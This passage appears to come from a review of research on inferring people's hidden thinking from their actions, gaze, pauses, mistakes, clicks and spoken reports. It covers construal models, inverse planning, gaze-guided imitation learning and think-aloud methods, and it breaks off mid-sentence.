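Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people plan in a simplified version of a problem, called a *construal*, which leaves out most of the objects in it. A good construal leads to a good plan while keeping few objects in mind. Its value is:

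VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

VOR stands for "value of representation". The construal c is the set of objects the planner considers, and |c| is the number of objects in it. π_c is the best plan for a world containing only those objects, and U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real world, which contains all the objects.

Suppose a driver wants to pass a slow car on a highway. Another car is in the passing lane, and a third is parked on the shoulder. With invented utilities of 10 for a safe pass and −50 for a likely crash, three of the possible construals compare as follows.

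| Objects in mind | Utility of the plan | Number of objects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow car | −50 | 1 | −51 |
| Slow car, car in the passing lane | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All three cars | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A driver should ignore a parked car that doesn't change the plan, because considering it takes effort. Ho and colleagues call the set of objects a person considers when planning a construal, and they value each construal by how good the resulting plan is minus the effort of considering those objects. They then use the softmax rule to turn these values into probabilities. The probability that a person has an object in mind is the sum of the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

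They tested these predictions with mazes that people could see in full. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. People gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the model predicted they would consider. But such ratings depend on memory, and someone might remember an obstacle only because the dot passed next to it.

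For a stricter test, the researchers designed four mazes in which some obstacles mattered to the choice of route but lay far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared after the first step, which forced people to plan ahead. People then said which of two positions an obstacle had occupied. They were more accurate, and more confident, about obstacles the model predicted they would consider.

Two control groups were given the same mazes but did no planning. One looked at each maze for as long as an earlier participant had, while watching for a red dot. The other followed a trail of markers along an earlier participant's path. After the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered, the model still helped predict what the planners remembered, so seeing the maze and moving through it did not fully explain the planners' memory.

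In another version, people saw the start and the goal but had to hover over an obstacle with the mouse to reveal it, which let the researchers measure planning as it happened. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they kept them in view on both sets of mazes (167 people on the first, 179 on the second).

Ho and colleagues also compared their construal model with ten other predictors, including algorithms that search through possible routes and simple measures of distance. On all five measures from the second set of mazes, leaving out the construal model worsened the combined prediction more than leaving out any other predictor. In the first experiment, however, an obstacle's distance from the path a person had taken contributed more to predicting awareness than the construal model did.

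The model describes which objects a planner should consider but doesn't explain how people find them. Computing the best construal for seven obstacles means making a plan for each of the 128 possible subsets, which is far more work than planning once with all seven. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, suggest a process that needs less computation. Their simulated planner imagines a path one step at a time and adds an obstacle only when the path is about to run into it.

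When they reanalyzed the maze data, the two models fit the memory test about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 for theirs and 0.93 for value-guided construal, which is another case of underdetermination. Their model fit the hover data better, with correlations of 0.88 against 0.65 on one set of mazes and 0.95 against 0.74 on the other. But the hover task may favor a model that looks things up as it goes, because people can't tell whether a hidden obstacle is irrelevant until they uncover it.

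### Inferring attention from actions

Most demonstrators don't rate their awareness or uncover objects with a mouse. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, try to infer attention from actions alone. They start from value-guided construal and add a term for habits of attention:

P(C) ∝ exp(VOR(C) + H(C))

H(C) = λ_ice × (ice patches in C) + λ_cone × (cones in C) + λ_parked × (parked cars in C)

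C is again the set of objects in mind. Each λ (lambda) is a *bias* toward noticing one type of object if positive, or toward ignoring it if negative. A driver from North Dakota might have a positive λ for ice, and a driver from southern California a negative λ.

The researchers illustrate this with a small grid world in which a car earns 100 points for reaching its goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone, and loses 100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. On ice, the car slips to the left or right with probability 0.4. A driver who considers everything steers around both ice patches. A driver with a moderate bias against noticing ice (λ_ice = −10) crosses the first patch but avoids the second. A driver with a strong bias (λ_ice = −100) crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

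The observer sees the route but not the construal, and therefore has to consider every construal the driver might have had:

P(route | λ) = Σ P(route | C) × P(C | λ)

where the sum runs over all possible sets of objects. Suppose that a driver who has noticed an ice patch crosses it 5% of the time, and one who has overlooked it crosses 90% of the time. If biased drivers overlook the patch 80% of the time, they cross it with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.73. If unbiased drivers overlook it 10% of the time, the figure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.14. Seeing one crossing therefore favors the biased driver by about five to one. (These percentages are invented.) The method searches for the λ values that make all the observed routes most probable.

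To test it, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with random biases between −50 and 50. They recorded 125 trips by each driver, five in each of 25 scenes, and tried to recover the biases from the trips. The estimates for cones and ice were close to the true values, but those for parked cars were much less accurate.

The most dangerous objects gave the worst estimates because the value of noticing a parked car far outweighs any bias. Noticing a cone directly in the driver's way saves 10 points and loses 1 for the extra object, a net gain of 9. A driver with a bias of −5 is very likely to notice the cone (98%), while a driver with a bias of −13 is very unlikely to (2%), so the two behave differently. Overlooking a parked car in the same place turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, so noticing it is worth about 199. Even with a bias of −50, a driver would almost certainly notice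 the car, so every driver in the simulation would steer around it. A parked car would reveal the bias only if noticing it mattered less, perhaps because a crash was unlikely.

If an object has no effect on the best route, a driver's route can't show whether they noticed it, because they would take the same route either way. Actions can reveal attention only when noticing something changes what the demonstrator does and the demonstrator doesn't always notice it.

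Banerjee and colleagues also tried ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that the driver has seen everything. They applied it to 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice. They supplied the true rewards and fitted an added reward for driving on ice, how randomly the driver acted, and how much the driver discounted later rewards. The best fit was still poor. The driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted model mostly crossed the first and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

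A planner given a reward for ice seeks out ice and still accounts for slipping, whereas a driver who has overlooked the ice does neither. A more flexible reward, such as the log-policy reward, could fit the driver's behavior on this one road but would not help predict it on another.

The researchers then moved to ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded human paths, but the drivers whose attention the method estimated were simulated. A trained driving policy controlled the car, while the software hid all but one of the other vehicles from the policy. The method reliably recovered three biases, including a tendency to notice vehicles on a collision course, for 215 simulated drivers. It needed about 12 minutes of driving from each.

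The calculation recovered biases from simulated drivers, which shows that it works when drivers choose what to notice in the way the model assumes, but human drivers may choose differently. Each simulated driver also kept the same construal for a whole trip, whereas a person would presumably notice a child running into the road halfway through.

### Mistaking an oversight for a preference

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the observer knows what the driver wants. Without that knowledge, the observer can't tell whether a driver who crosses ice overlooked it or enjoys sliding. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study what happens when an observer has to infer both the construal and the goal.

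In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The only way to the bakery is through a building that she doesn't realize is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows she can get through will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The researchers turned this into three mazes with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some walls had light blue notches that a person could walk through, but not everyone noticed them. In the hardest case, the demonstrator preferred pink but overlooked the notches. The demonstrator went to pink in the one maze where it was reachable without a notch, and to yellow in the other two.

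An inverse reinforcement learning program that inferred only the reward assigned a high probability to the demonstrator preferring yellow. A second program evaluated every combination of reward and construal, and correctly inferred a preference for pink. It could explain both trips to yellow as oversights, but someone who preferred yellow would have had little reason to go to pink.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People's average judgments about the goals correlated at 0.970 with those of the program that considered construals and at 0.757 with those of the one that did not. Each correlation rests on only four cases, so the hardest case accounts for much of the difference. The researchers also told participants that some people might not notice the notches, and asked whether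 each demonstrator had noticed them. People can evidently separate an oversight from a preference when told that an oversight is possible, but, as with the commuter's habits, they may not think of it unprompted.

The researchers also helped the program by specifying which feature a demonstrator might overlook. Alice could have missed the unlocked door, the bakery's sign or its opening hours. An observer who considers only the door can still be confidently wrong about what she likes.

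### Training a policy on gaze

An eye tracker records, many times a second, where the demonstrator looks during the task. This gives evidence about attention that doesn't depend on a model of planning. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) groups methods that use this data into three families. Some penalize a policy for relying on places where the demonstrator did not look. Others crop or mask the image around the gaze, and the rest train the policy to predict the demonstrator's gaze along with the action.

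Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use a penalty. Their method works as follows:

1. It places a soft-edged spot on each video frame where the demonstrator was looking. It adds fainter spots for nearby frames, because people remember what they have just seen and often look at things shortly before using them. The result is a map with values from 0 to 1.
2. It computes a similar map for the policy from the strength of the signals at each position in the last image-processing layer of the network.
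3. It trains the policy to minimize (cloning error) + w × (average squared difference between the two maps), where w sets how much the gaze counts.

The finished policy needs no eye tracker, because gaze affects only its training.

The researchers recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of simulated driving. They trained policies on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the player's previous action on the screen, a misleading cue like the brake light. Compared with plain behavioral cloning, GABRIL raised scores by an average of 13.0% in the ordinary games and 27.1% in the versions with the cue. In the simulator, it raised the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones.

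In the ordinary games, OREO, which hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, also gained 13.0%. Gaze had a clearer advantage in games with the misleading cue on screen, where OREO gained only 11.3%. But gaze did not remove the confusion. In Q*bert, adding the cue cut the plain policy's score from 8,646 to 3,597 and GABRIL's from 9,306 to 5,840. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem. A map of screen locations can't stop a policy from using the right objects to infer the player's last action.

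The newest results come from real robots. For *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) recorded 12,000 demonstrations by people who operated a robot while watching its camera feed. They trained policies that take images and a written instruction, and penalized differences between the operator's gaze and the policy's *attention*, the weights that control how much each part of the image contributes to a calculation in a neural network. The average success rate over 18 tasks rose from 48.1% to 58.6%.

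On six of the tasks, the researchers replaced the recorded gaze with other targets for the policy's attention.

| Target for the policy's attention | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| The operator's recorded gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by software | 67.2% |
| The center of the image | 55.5% |
| All parts of the image equally | 49.5% |

The operator's own gaze worked best, so the benefit depends on where the network's attention is directed. But predicted gaze produced a little over half of the gain. The earlier *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Pani and Yang, 2026) used only predicted gaze and raised success on one set of simulated tasks from 85.9% to 95.5%. Much of the benefit apparently comes from knowing where people tend to look in such scenes, rather than what a particular demonstrator attended to.

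### Looking without using, and using without looking

Training on gaze assumes that people look at what they use. GABRIL makes this assumption precise with a short proof that a policy will ignore irrelevant cues if the demonstrator's gaze never depends on those cues and if the gaze map alone determines everything the policy extracts from the image. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. Even experts get distracted, and a policy needs more information than where someone looked. For example, a gaze map can show that a driver looked at a traffic light, but not whether the light was red.

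People look at things that play no part in the decision a learner wants to copy. A driver who glances down to check the speed also brings the brake light into the gaze map, which would steer the policy toward a cue it should ignore. Demonstration equipment can also cause irrelevant glances. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (2025) compared devices for demonstrating pick-and-place tasks and found that the more restrictive ones shifted people's gaze toward cues for monitoring the controls. Someone who checks whether the gripper is responding is attending to the device, and a robot with no such device to operate gains little from copying those glances.

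People also use things they don't look at directly. Drivers can stay in their lane while looking far down the road because they see the lane markings in their peripheral vision. A gaze map doesn't highlight those markings, so a strict penalty would train the policy to ignore them. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) measures how much central vision, peripheral vision and earlier moments each contribute to players' decisions in Atari games.

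The robot experiments are consistent with this concern. When Pani, Yuan and colleagues made the gaze penalty 10,000 times stronger than its best setting, average success on the six tasks fell from 73.5% to 38.0%, well below the 59.5% for a policy trained without gaze. The policy may have needed parts of the scene that the operators saw only in their peripheral vision. The researchers offer a simpler explanation, that such a strong penalty overpowers the training on actions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

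A higher success rate shows that looking where the demonstrator looked helps the policy, but not that the demonstrator used what they looked at. An operator might look at a cup's handle but guide the gripper by the rim, and a policy that learned to rely on the handle could still pick up the cup.

A more direct test is to change one thing in the scene and see whether the demonstrator acts differently. If someone switches on the brake light by itself and the driver keeps going, the light wasn't the reason for braking. De Haan and colleagues built a learning method around this idea. They train a network to act on any chosen subset of the inputs, then ask the expert what to do in the situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets. When no expert is available, they can instead try out the subsets and keep the one that earns the most reward. That version finds the inputs that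 lead to good driving, which aren't necessarily the ones the expert relied on.

Researchers can't run every such test on people. De Haan and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner might encounter. In a simulator, a researcher could safely remove the pedestrian and see whether the driver still brakes. If the driver no longer brakes, the pedestrian mattered, but the test doesn't show whether the driver looked straight at the pedestrian or only caught a movement at the edge of the windshield.

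## Inferring hidden thinking from pauses, mistakes and information search

Someone solving a puzzle in their head may do nothing visible for half a minute, but an observer can still learn from the pause, because hard problems usually take longer than easy ones. A long pause over an easy problem suggests distraction, and a quick answer to a hard one suggests that the person already knew the answer. The observer needs some idea of how much thinking the problem requires to draw either conclusion.

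### Reading a pause

In *Thinking about Thinking as Rational Computation*, Berke, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2023) modeled this kind of inference with a sliding puzzle called Rush Hour. Toy cars sit on a six-by-six grid, and each can slide only along its own row or column. The player has to clear a red car's path to the exit.

Their model starts with a solver, a program that stands in for the person thinking. It works backwards from the goal. If a car blocks the red one, the solver adds the smaller goal of moving that car, and if something blocks that car in turn, it adds another. To save effort, it estimates what each option will cost:

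cost of clearing a blockage = cost of the cheapest move that clears it

cost of a move = 1 + cost of clearing everything in its way + 1 if the car would then block a later move in the plan

Suppose a green car can slide out of the way at once, while a light blue car can do so only after a dark blue car moves. Clearing the green car takes one move and clearing the light blue car takes two, so the solver will probably start with the green car. The estimates usually cover only one move ahead, so the solver can still follow a bad plan. It starts over when it gets stuck, goes in circles or loses track of a long plan. The number of moves it considers therefore varies from run to run and can exceed the number in the solution.

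The next step is to convert considered moves into seconds. The model assumes an average of 1.8 seconds per considered move, with a standard deviation of 0.65. These figures come from an informal test in which five people each solved four puzzles in their heads. Finally, the model assumes that half of all pauses include a daydream, which may last anywhere from 0 to 60 seconds:

pause = moves considered × time per move + length of any daydream

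Take a puzzle that requires 8 considered moves. If the solver's speed stays the same throughout the puzzle, thinking takes 14.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 8 × 0.65 = 5.2 seconds. Now suppose the pause lasts 15 seconds. The two explanations give that length the following probabilities per second:

- No daydream: 0.076, the height of the bell curve for thinking time at 15 seconds.
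- Daydream: 0.55 × 1/60 ≈ 0.0091. Thinking has to take less than 15 seconds, which has a probability of 0.55, and the daydream has to fill exactly the time left over.

Since the two explanations start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(daydream | 15 seconds) = 0.0091 ÷ (0.0091 + 0.076) ≈ 0.11

A 30-second pause is three standard deviations longer than the average thinking time, so the first figure drops to 0.00085 while the second rises to 0.0166. The probability of a daydream is then about 0.95. But if the puzzle had required 16 considered moves, the same 30-second pause would give a probability of only about 0.19. (The full model also allows for uncertainty about the number of moves and for errors in judging time, which this calculation ignores.)

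Berke and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments in two experiments, each with 120 participants. In the first, the researchers told participants that someone named Alex was solving puzzles but sometimes daydreamed. Participants watched videos in which a puzzle stayed still for 2.5 to 60 seconds, the words "Got it!" appeared, and the shortest solution played. They then judged how much of each pause Alex had spent daydreaming.

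In the second experiment, the pauses lasted from 1 to 10 seconds, and participants learned that Alex had solved all the puzzles before. They judged how much of each solution Alex had remembered. The model for this experiment assumes that Alex can remember the rest of the solution at any point. If an 8-move puzzle takes Alex 3.6 seconds, which is about the time needed to consider two moves, the best guess is that Alex remembered the other six.

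The researchers also tried two rival models. One replaces the solver with a search that checks every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, without favoring promising moves. The other predicts the judgments from the number of moves in the solution. The table shows how well each model's predictions correlated with participants' average judgments.

| Model | Daydreaming | Remembering |
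|---|---|---|
| Solver that saves effort | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Search that checks everything in order | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Number of moves in the solution | 0.67 | 0.23 |

The exhaustive search does fairly well, so much of the agreement comes from having any reasonable estimate of a puzzle's difficulty. Assuming that Alex saves effort improves the fit less, but reliably in both experiments. The move count is easy to beat because it ignores how long the pause lasted. A rule that combined the two would have been a harder test.

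Participants may have estimated the difficulty by solving the puzzles themselves. In a follow-up with 300 people, Berke, Sterling and colleagues found that all but six had tried to do so at least some of the time (*No signatures of first-person biases in Theory of Mind judgments about thinking*). If people assumed that Alex thought as fast as they did, fast solvers would attribute more of the same pause to daydreaming than slow solvers would. But participants' speed on a separate set of puzzles was almost uncorrelated with their judgments of Alex (0.02 and 0.04 in two analyses). Perhaps people use their own attempt to work out how many steps a puzzle takes, and then estimate separately how fast someone else would take them.

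This approach is called *Bayesian inverse reasoning*. An early version, in *Thinking about thinking through inverse reasoning* (2021), explained an agent's pauses in a maze. *People Reconstruct Others' Cognitive Processes by Representing Their Minds as Computational Systems* extends it to judgments about what someone is thinking about and how fast they reason. Its six experiments also support both findings about self-simulation, that people use their own thinking to estimate how demanding a problem is and that their judgments of others remain unbiased.

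Alex is fictional, however, and the researchers chose the length of each pause. As in the maze study by Baker and colleagues, the correlations therefore show how people interpret what they see, but not how accurate those interpretations are. To test whether people are right, researchers would need real solvers whose distractions they knew about, perhaps because they had interrupted some of them.

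### Inferring preferences from response times

Response times can also reveal how strongly someone prefers what they chose. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, give the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over hiking, then takes a long time to choose a movie over a museum. The choices alone don't show whether the friend would rather hike or go to the museum. The hesitation suggests the friend would prefer the museum, because it was harder to choose between the museum and the movie.

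Their model, known as a *drift diffusion model*, treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold. A person choosing between A and B keeps a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for A pushes the total up, evidence for B pushes it down, and random noise moves it both ways. The average push is the *drift*:

drift = sensitivity × (value of A − value of B)

The person chooses A when the total reaches the threshold +θ (theta) and B when it reaches −θ. A more careful person has a higher threshold, which makes decisions slower but more accurate because noise is less likely to carry the total to the wrong side. The table shows the average decision time for someone who prefers A and how often they choose it. The drift and threshold values are invented, and the noise is set to 1.

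| | Strong preference (drift 1) | Weak preference (drift 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (threshold 2) | 1.9 seconds, 98% | 3.7 seconds, 73% |
| Careless (threshold 1) | 0.8 seconds, 88% | 1.0 seconds, 62% |

A careless person with a weak preference decides faster, on average, than a careful person with a strong one. So an observer who doesn't know how careful someone is can't tell whether a quick choice reflects a strong preference or a lack of thought.

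Gates and colleagues tested whether people draw the inferences the model predicts. In one experiment, 415 people watched videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. They rated the strength of the chooser's preference from 0 (neutral) to 50 (strongest). The average rating fell by about 3 points for each extra second.

Another experiment used the logic of the movie example. The chooser took 3 seconds to pick A over B and 9 seconds to pick A over C, and 478 people predicted the choice between B and C. They leaned toward C, as the model predicts, but only by 8 points out of a possible 50. When the earlier choices alone settled the order (for example, B over A and A over C), the predictions leaned 22 to 25 points in the right direction.

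In three more experiments, the researchers described the chooser as careful or careless. Participants inferred stronger preferences when the chooser was careful and, again, when the choice was fast. The model also predicts that speed matters more when the chooser is careful, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the three experiments.

The researchers staged the videos with set delays, so viewers had no true preference to discover, as with Alex. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024), in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone*, used real choosers instead. They asked 16 people to pick between pairs of allocations, each dividing points between the chooser and another person. Each chooser had an ideal division and should like options more the closer they were to it. Someone who ideally wants 60% of the points should hesitate between 50% and 70%,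 which are equally far from the ideal, but quickly choose 60% over 90%.

The response times of all 16 people fit this pattern. Estimates of their ideal divisions based only on response times correlated at 0.83 with estimates based only on choices, so the times contained a lot of information about what people wanted.

Next, 46 observers watched 12 decisions by each chooser and estimated the chooser's ideal division. Depending on the condition, they saw the choices, the response times, both or neither.

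| What observers saw | Correlation with the chooser's preference |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Response times only | 0.41 |
| Choices only | 0.84 |
| Both | 0.84 |

People can therefore learn something about a stranger's preferences from timing alone, but much less than from choices, and seeing both was no better than seeing only the choices. Observers who saw only the times also did much worse than an ideal Bayesian observer would have done with the same decisions.

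A fast decision is hard to interpret when the observer can't see which option the person chose. A slow decision suggests that the person's ideal division is near the midpoint between the two options, while a fast one suggests that it is farther away, on either side. Bavard and colleagues found that a simple rule describes observers better than ideal Bayesian inference does. Observers move their estimate toward the midpoint after a slow decision, but after a fast one they assume that the person chose the option they already expected. An observer whose initial estimate is wrong could therefore treat every fast decision as confirmation.

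These experiments concern the chooser's preference. Gates and colleagues tried a second model, in which evidence builds up differently, and it made the same basic predictions. Response times can thus support a conclusion about what someone wants even if they don't determine which mechanism produced the decision.

### Mistakes as evidence of limited planning

The softmax rule used in inverse planning treats mistakes as random, with worse mistakes less likely. But someone who thinks only a few steps ahead makes more predictable mistakes. They choose well when an action's consequences are close and badly when the consequences are far off. Researchers who include this limit in their models can infer from a mistake what the person was trying to do and how far ahead they were planning.

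*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze that contains three gems and several locked doors. Each key works only once. In one example, a player heading for the blue gem uses a key on the first door without realizing that the route requires more keys, and can then no longer reach the gem. An observer who assumes good planning would take this as evidence that the player wanted something else, but a person watching would probably conclude that the player wanted the blue gem and didn't think far enough ahead.

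The researchers model such a player as follows:

1. The player has a goal, such as the blue gem.
2. The player searches for a plan until a randomly drawn *search budget* runs out. The budget is the number of possible situations the player can examine.
3. The player follows a partial plan toward a promising situation found during the search.
4. When that plan ends or something unexpected happens, the player draws a new budget and plans again.

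Their method, *Sequential Inverse Plan Search*, uses this model to infer goals from observed steps. It starts with a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After every observed step, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the step and less to the others. It extends a guess's plan only when that plan runs out. Each goal's estimated probability is its share of the total weight.

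The researchers compared this with a version of inverse planning that uses softmax noise. In another example, a player heading for the blue gem picks up one key, moves on, and turns back for a second. The noise model still favored the yellow gem after this, because it treats undoing a step as a fairly common mistake. The planning model switched to the blue gem, as did human observers. Over ten routes, the planning model's estimates correlated at 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for the noise model. This was a pilot study with only eight observers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

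Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the method on routes produced by five people. Three quarters of the way through a route, the method's top guess among three possible gems was correct 79% of the time. In a second game, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was correct 73% of the time. These tests measure whether the method identified the goal, but not whether the partial plans it inferred matched what the players had in mind.

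Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimate the amount of planning itself. They assume that each person, or group of similar people, has a typical range of planning budgets:

P(action | person) = Σ P(budget | person) × P(action | goal, budget)

where the sum runs over all possible budgets. Trying every budget sounds slow, but many planning algorithms improve their answer step by step. A single run of 20 steps therefore also gives the answers for every shorter budget.

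Imagine two chess positions, each with one winning move. In the first, the move wins at once. In the second, it wins only after a long series of exchanges. If the alternatives are equally bad, softmax noise predicts that a player will find both moves equally often, because the probability of choosing a move depends only on how good the moves are. A planner with a small budget will find the first move and probably miss the second, so the moves a player finds and misses are evidence about the player's budget.

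Jacob and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, the researchers set budgets for five simulated agents that walked through mazes. In the second, human speakers described one of three colors so that a listener could pick it out. The speaker's budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the listener would interpret the words. For example, a speaker might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch was more obviously purple. In the third, humans played chess, and the budget was the number of steps in a computer search for their moves.

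| Task | Accuracy with inferred budgets | Accuracy of the rival model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting simulated agents' next steps | 44% | 20% |
| Identifying the color a speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Predicting chess players' next moves | 44.2% | 43.8% |

The rival model used softmax noise in the first two tasks. In chess, it used a fixed-length search and varied how heavily players relied on their first impressions. The two human rows group people by skill. When the researchers grouped the color games by difficulty instead, the budget model did slightly worse than the noise model (82.7% versus 83.5%).

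The budget method recovered the simulated agents' budgets almost perfectly, but the researchers had generated those agents' behavior with the same planning model the method assumes. On human data, it predicted behavior little better than competing methods did, so there is not much reason to prefer it if the only aim is to predict the next chess move.

Judging by their inferred budgets, the weakest pairs in the color game appeared to use words literally, while stronger pairs sometimes reasoned about the listener. In chess, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. The effect of time is the best evidence that the budgets measure something about thinking, because a time limit directly restricts how long a player can search.

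The connection with ratings is harder to interpret. The chess model evaluates positions in the same way for every player, so an expert who sees at a glance that a move is good could look like someone who searched longer. A budget can be interpreted only by assuming a particular method of thinking, as with the number of seconds per considered move in Rush Hour.

### Turning planning steps into clicks

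A pause may suggest how much someone thought, and a mistake may suggest where the thinking stopped, but neither reveals much about the order in which the person considered things. Psychologists can infer that order by hiding the information people need and recording how they uncover it. In a task called *Mouselab*, people choose among options such as gambles or apartments and click to reveal the details of each. *Mouselab-MDP* (for "Markov decision process") extends this to decisions with several steps.

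*A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies* (Jain, Callaway and colleagues, 2022) describes one version, in which a participant guides a spider through a web. The spider takes three steps from the center along one of six routes. Each stop hides a gain or loss of up to $48, and the participant can pay $1 to reveal the amount at any stop. When the participant has seen enough, they choose a route and receive its total minus the fees.

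The web has only six routes but 12 hidden stops. Even without clicking on any stop twice, a participant could produce about 1.3 billion click sequences. Two people who pick the same route can therefore have very different click records. One may start with nearby stops and work outward, while the other checks the final stops first and works backward from the best one. Working backward makes sense here because the largest gains and losses are at the end.

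Jain and colleagues compiled 79 strategies of this kind and grouped them into 13 types. Their software uses Bayes' rule to infer which strategy a participant probably used in each round. It allows for slips, changes of strategy between rounds, and participants who use no known strategy.

The researchers had to inspect the clicks by hand to find the 79 strategies. Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder partly automated this work in *Automatic Discovery and Description of Human Planning Strategies* (2021), using a program that learns to imitate the clicks and translates the resulting rules into English. The program found four strategies, which covered about half of the relevant cases, and its descriptions were about as easy to understand as those written by people.

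Clicks can also show people discovering a new way to plan. He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, designed a web in which one unusual strategy worked best. Exactly one branch began with a gain, and it ended in two stops, one worth +50 and the other −50. Revealing a stop deducted 1 point near the center, 3 in the middle and 30 at the edge. The best strategy was to find the good branch by revealing stops near the center, then reveal just one of its two final stops, since the value of one determined the value of the other.

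Of the 349 participants, 0.79% used this strategy in the first round and 28.57% used it in the last, after 120 rounds. The routes alone would have been much weaker evidence of the strategy. Someone who found the good branch and guessed the last turn would reach +50 half the time, and their route would then look the same as that of someone who had worked out the trick or someone who had unnecessarily revealed both stops.

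A weakness of Mouselab-MDP is that making people click may change how they plan. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that "the means of observation might disturb the normal processes" of decision-making. A person planning a road trip already knows many of the facts and can think of them in any order, whereas in the spider task people must click and pay to reveal each fact. This probably discourages them from considering options idly or checking the same thing twice, and may lead them to plan more systematically than they otherwise would.

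The fees also help determine which strategy is best. In He and Lieder's web, revealing only one final stop is worthwhile partly because each reveal costs 30 points. Without fees, participants would have no reason to avoid revealing everything. The experiment is good evidence that people can learn to adapt their planning to its costs, but weaker evidence about which strategies they use when planning takes only mental effort.

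Defenders of the method can reply that thinking also takes effort, and that the fee makes this effort measurable. But people may differ in how much they dislike planning. In a dissertation on individual differences in planning, Felso uses Mouselab-MDP to estimate this dislike for each person, and argues that seemingly poor planning may be optimal for someone who strongly dislikes looking far ahead. A participant who makes only two clicks could be a careless planner or a sensible one who finds planning tiring.

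Researchers can test the objection by giving people the same problem with and without hidden information. Ho and colleagues did something similar with their mazes, and their model predicted people's attention to obstacles in both versions. This makes it less likely that uncovering the obstacles created the whole pattern, although it doesn't show that people considered the obstacles in the same order.

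Even if having to click doesn't change how participants think, the clicks record only their requests for information. Once two numbers are visible, a participant can add them, compare them with a third or forget one without touching the mouse. A click on a distant stop shows that the participant wanted to know its value, but not whether they were comparing two routes, checking a guess or just curious. To find out, a researcher would probably have to ask them.

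## What people's spoken reports reveal about their reasoning

Researchers can ask people to talk while they work or to explain themselves afterwards. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists had treated the two as the same and dismissed both. In a *think-aloud* study, people say whatever comes to mind as they solve a problem. Researchers don't ask them for reasons, and their reports are closer to a list of passing thoughts than to an explanation.

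### What people can say while they think

Ericsson and Simon argue that using a spoken report requires a theory of how people produce one. Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can say these items aloud as they come up, but they have to retrieve anything else from long-term memory, if it is there, or infer it.

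Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head might think at different moments of the 7, the carried 3, the partial product 315 and the answer 765, and could mention any of these when thinking aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 has less to report, because most adults remember that the answer is 7. Practice has a similar effect on longer tasks. Ericsson and Simon compare it to compiling a computer program, which makes the program faster but hides its intermediate results. An expert's spoken report may therefore leave out the steps that a beginner most needs to hear.

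In this theory, the value of a report depends on what the speaker has to do to produce it.

| Request | What the speaker has to do | Value as evidence of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Say what comes to mind while working | Speak the contents of short-term memory, sometimes putting images into words | Good, but with gaps |
| Recall one problem just after finishing it | Retrieve a recent memory | Fairly good |
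| Explain each step while working | Attend to things they would otherwise ignore | Doubtful, because explaining can change the thinking |
| Describe a general method after many problems | Combine memories and fill in the rest | Poor |
| Say what they would have done in another situation | Imagine it | None, because there is nothing to remember |

The wording of a question also affects how much the answer reveals. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted remark about trying to reach X is hard to explain unless the person had X in mind.

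Ericsson and Simon found only one study claiming that people's running commentary contradicted their behavior. In it, Verplanck and Oskamp had people sort illustrated cards into two piles while stating the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct rule only 48.4% of the time. However, someone with no rule would still place half the cards correctly by luck. If people knew the answer on a fraction k of the trials and guessed on the rest, then:

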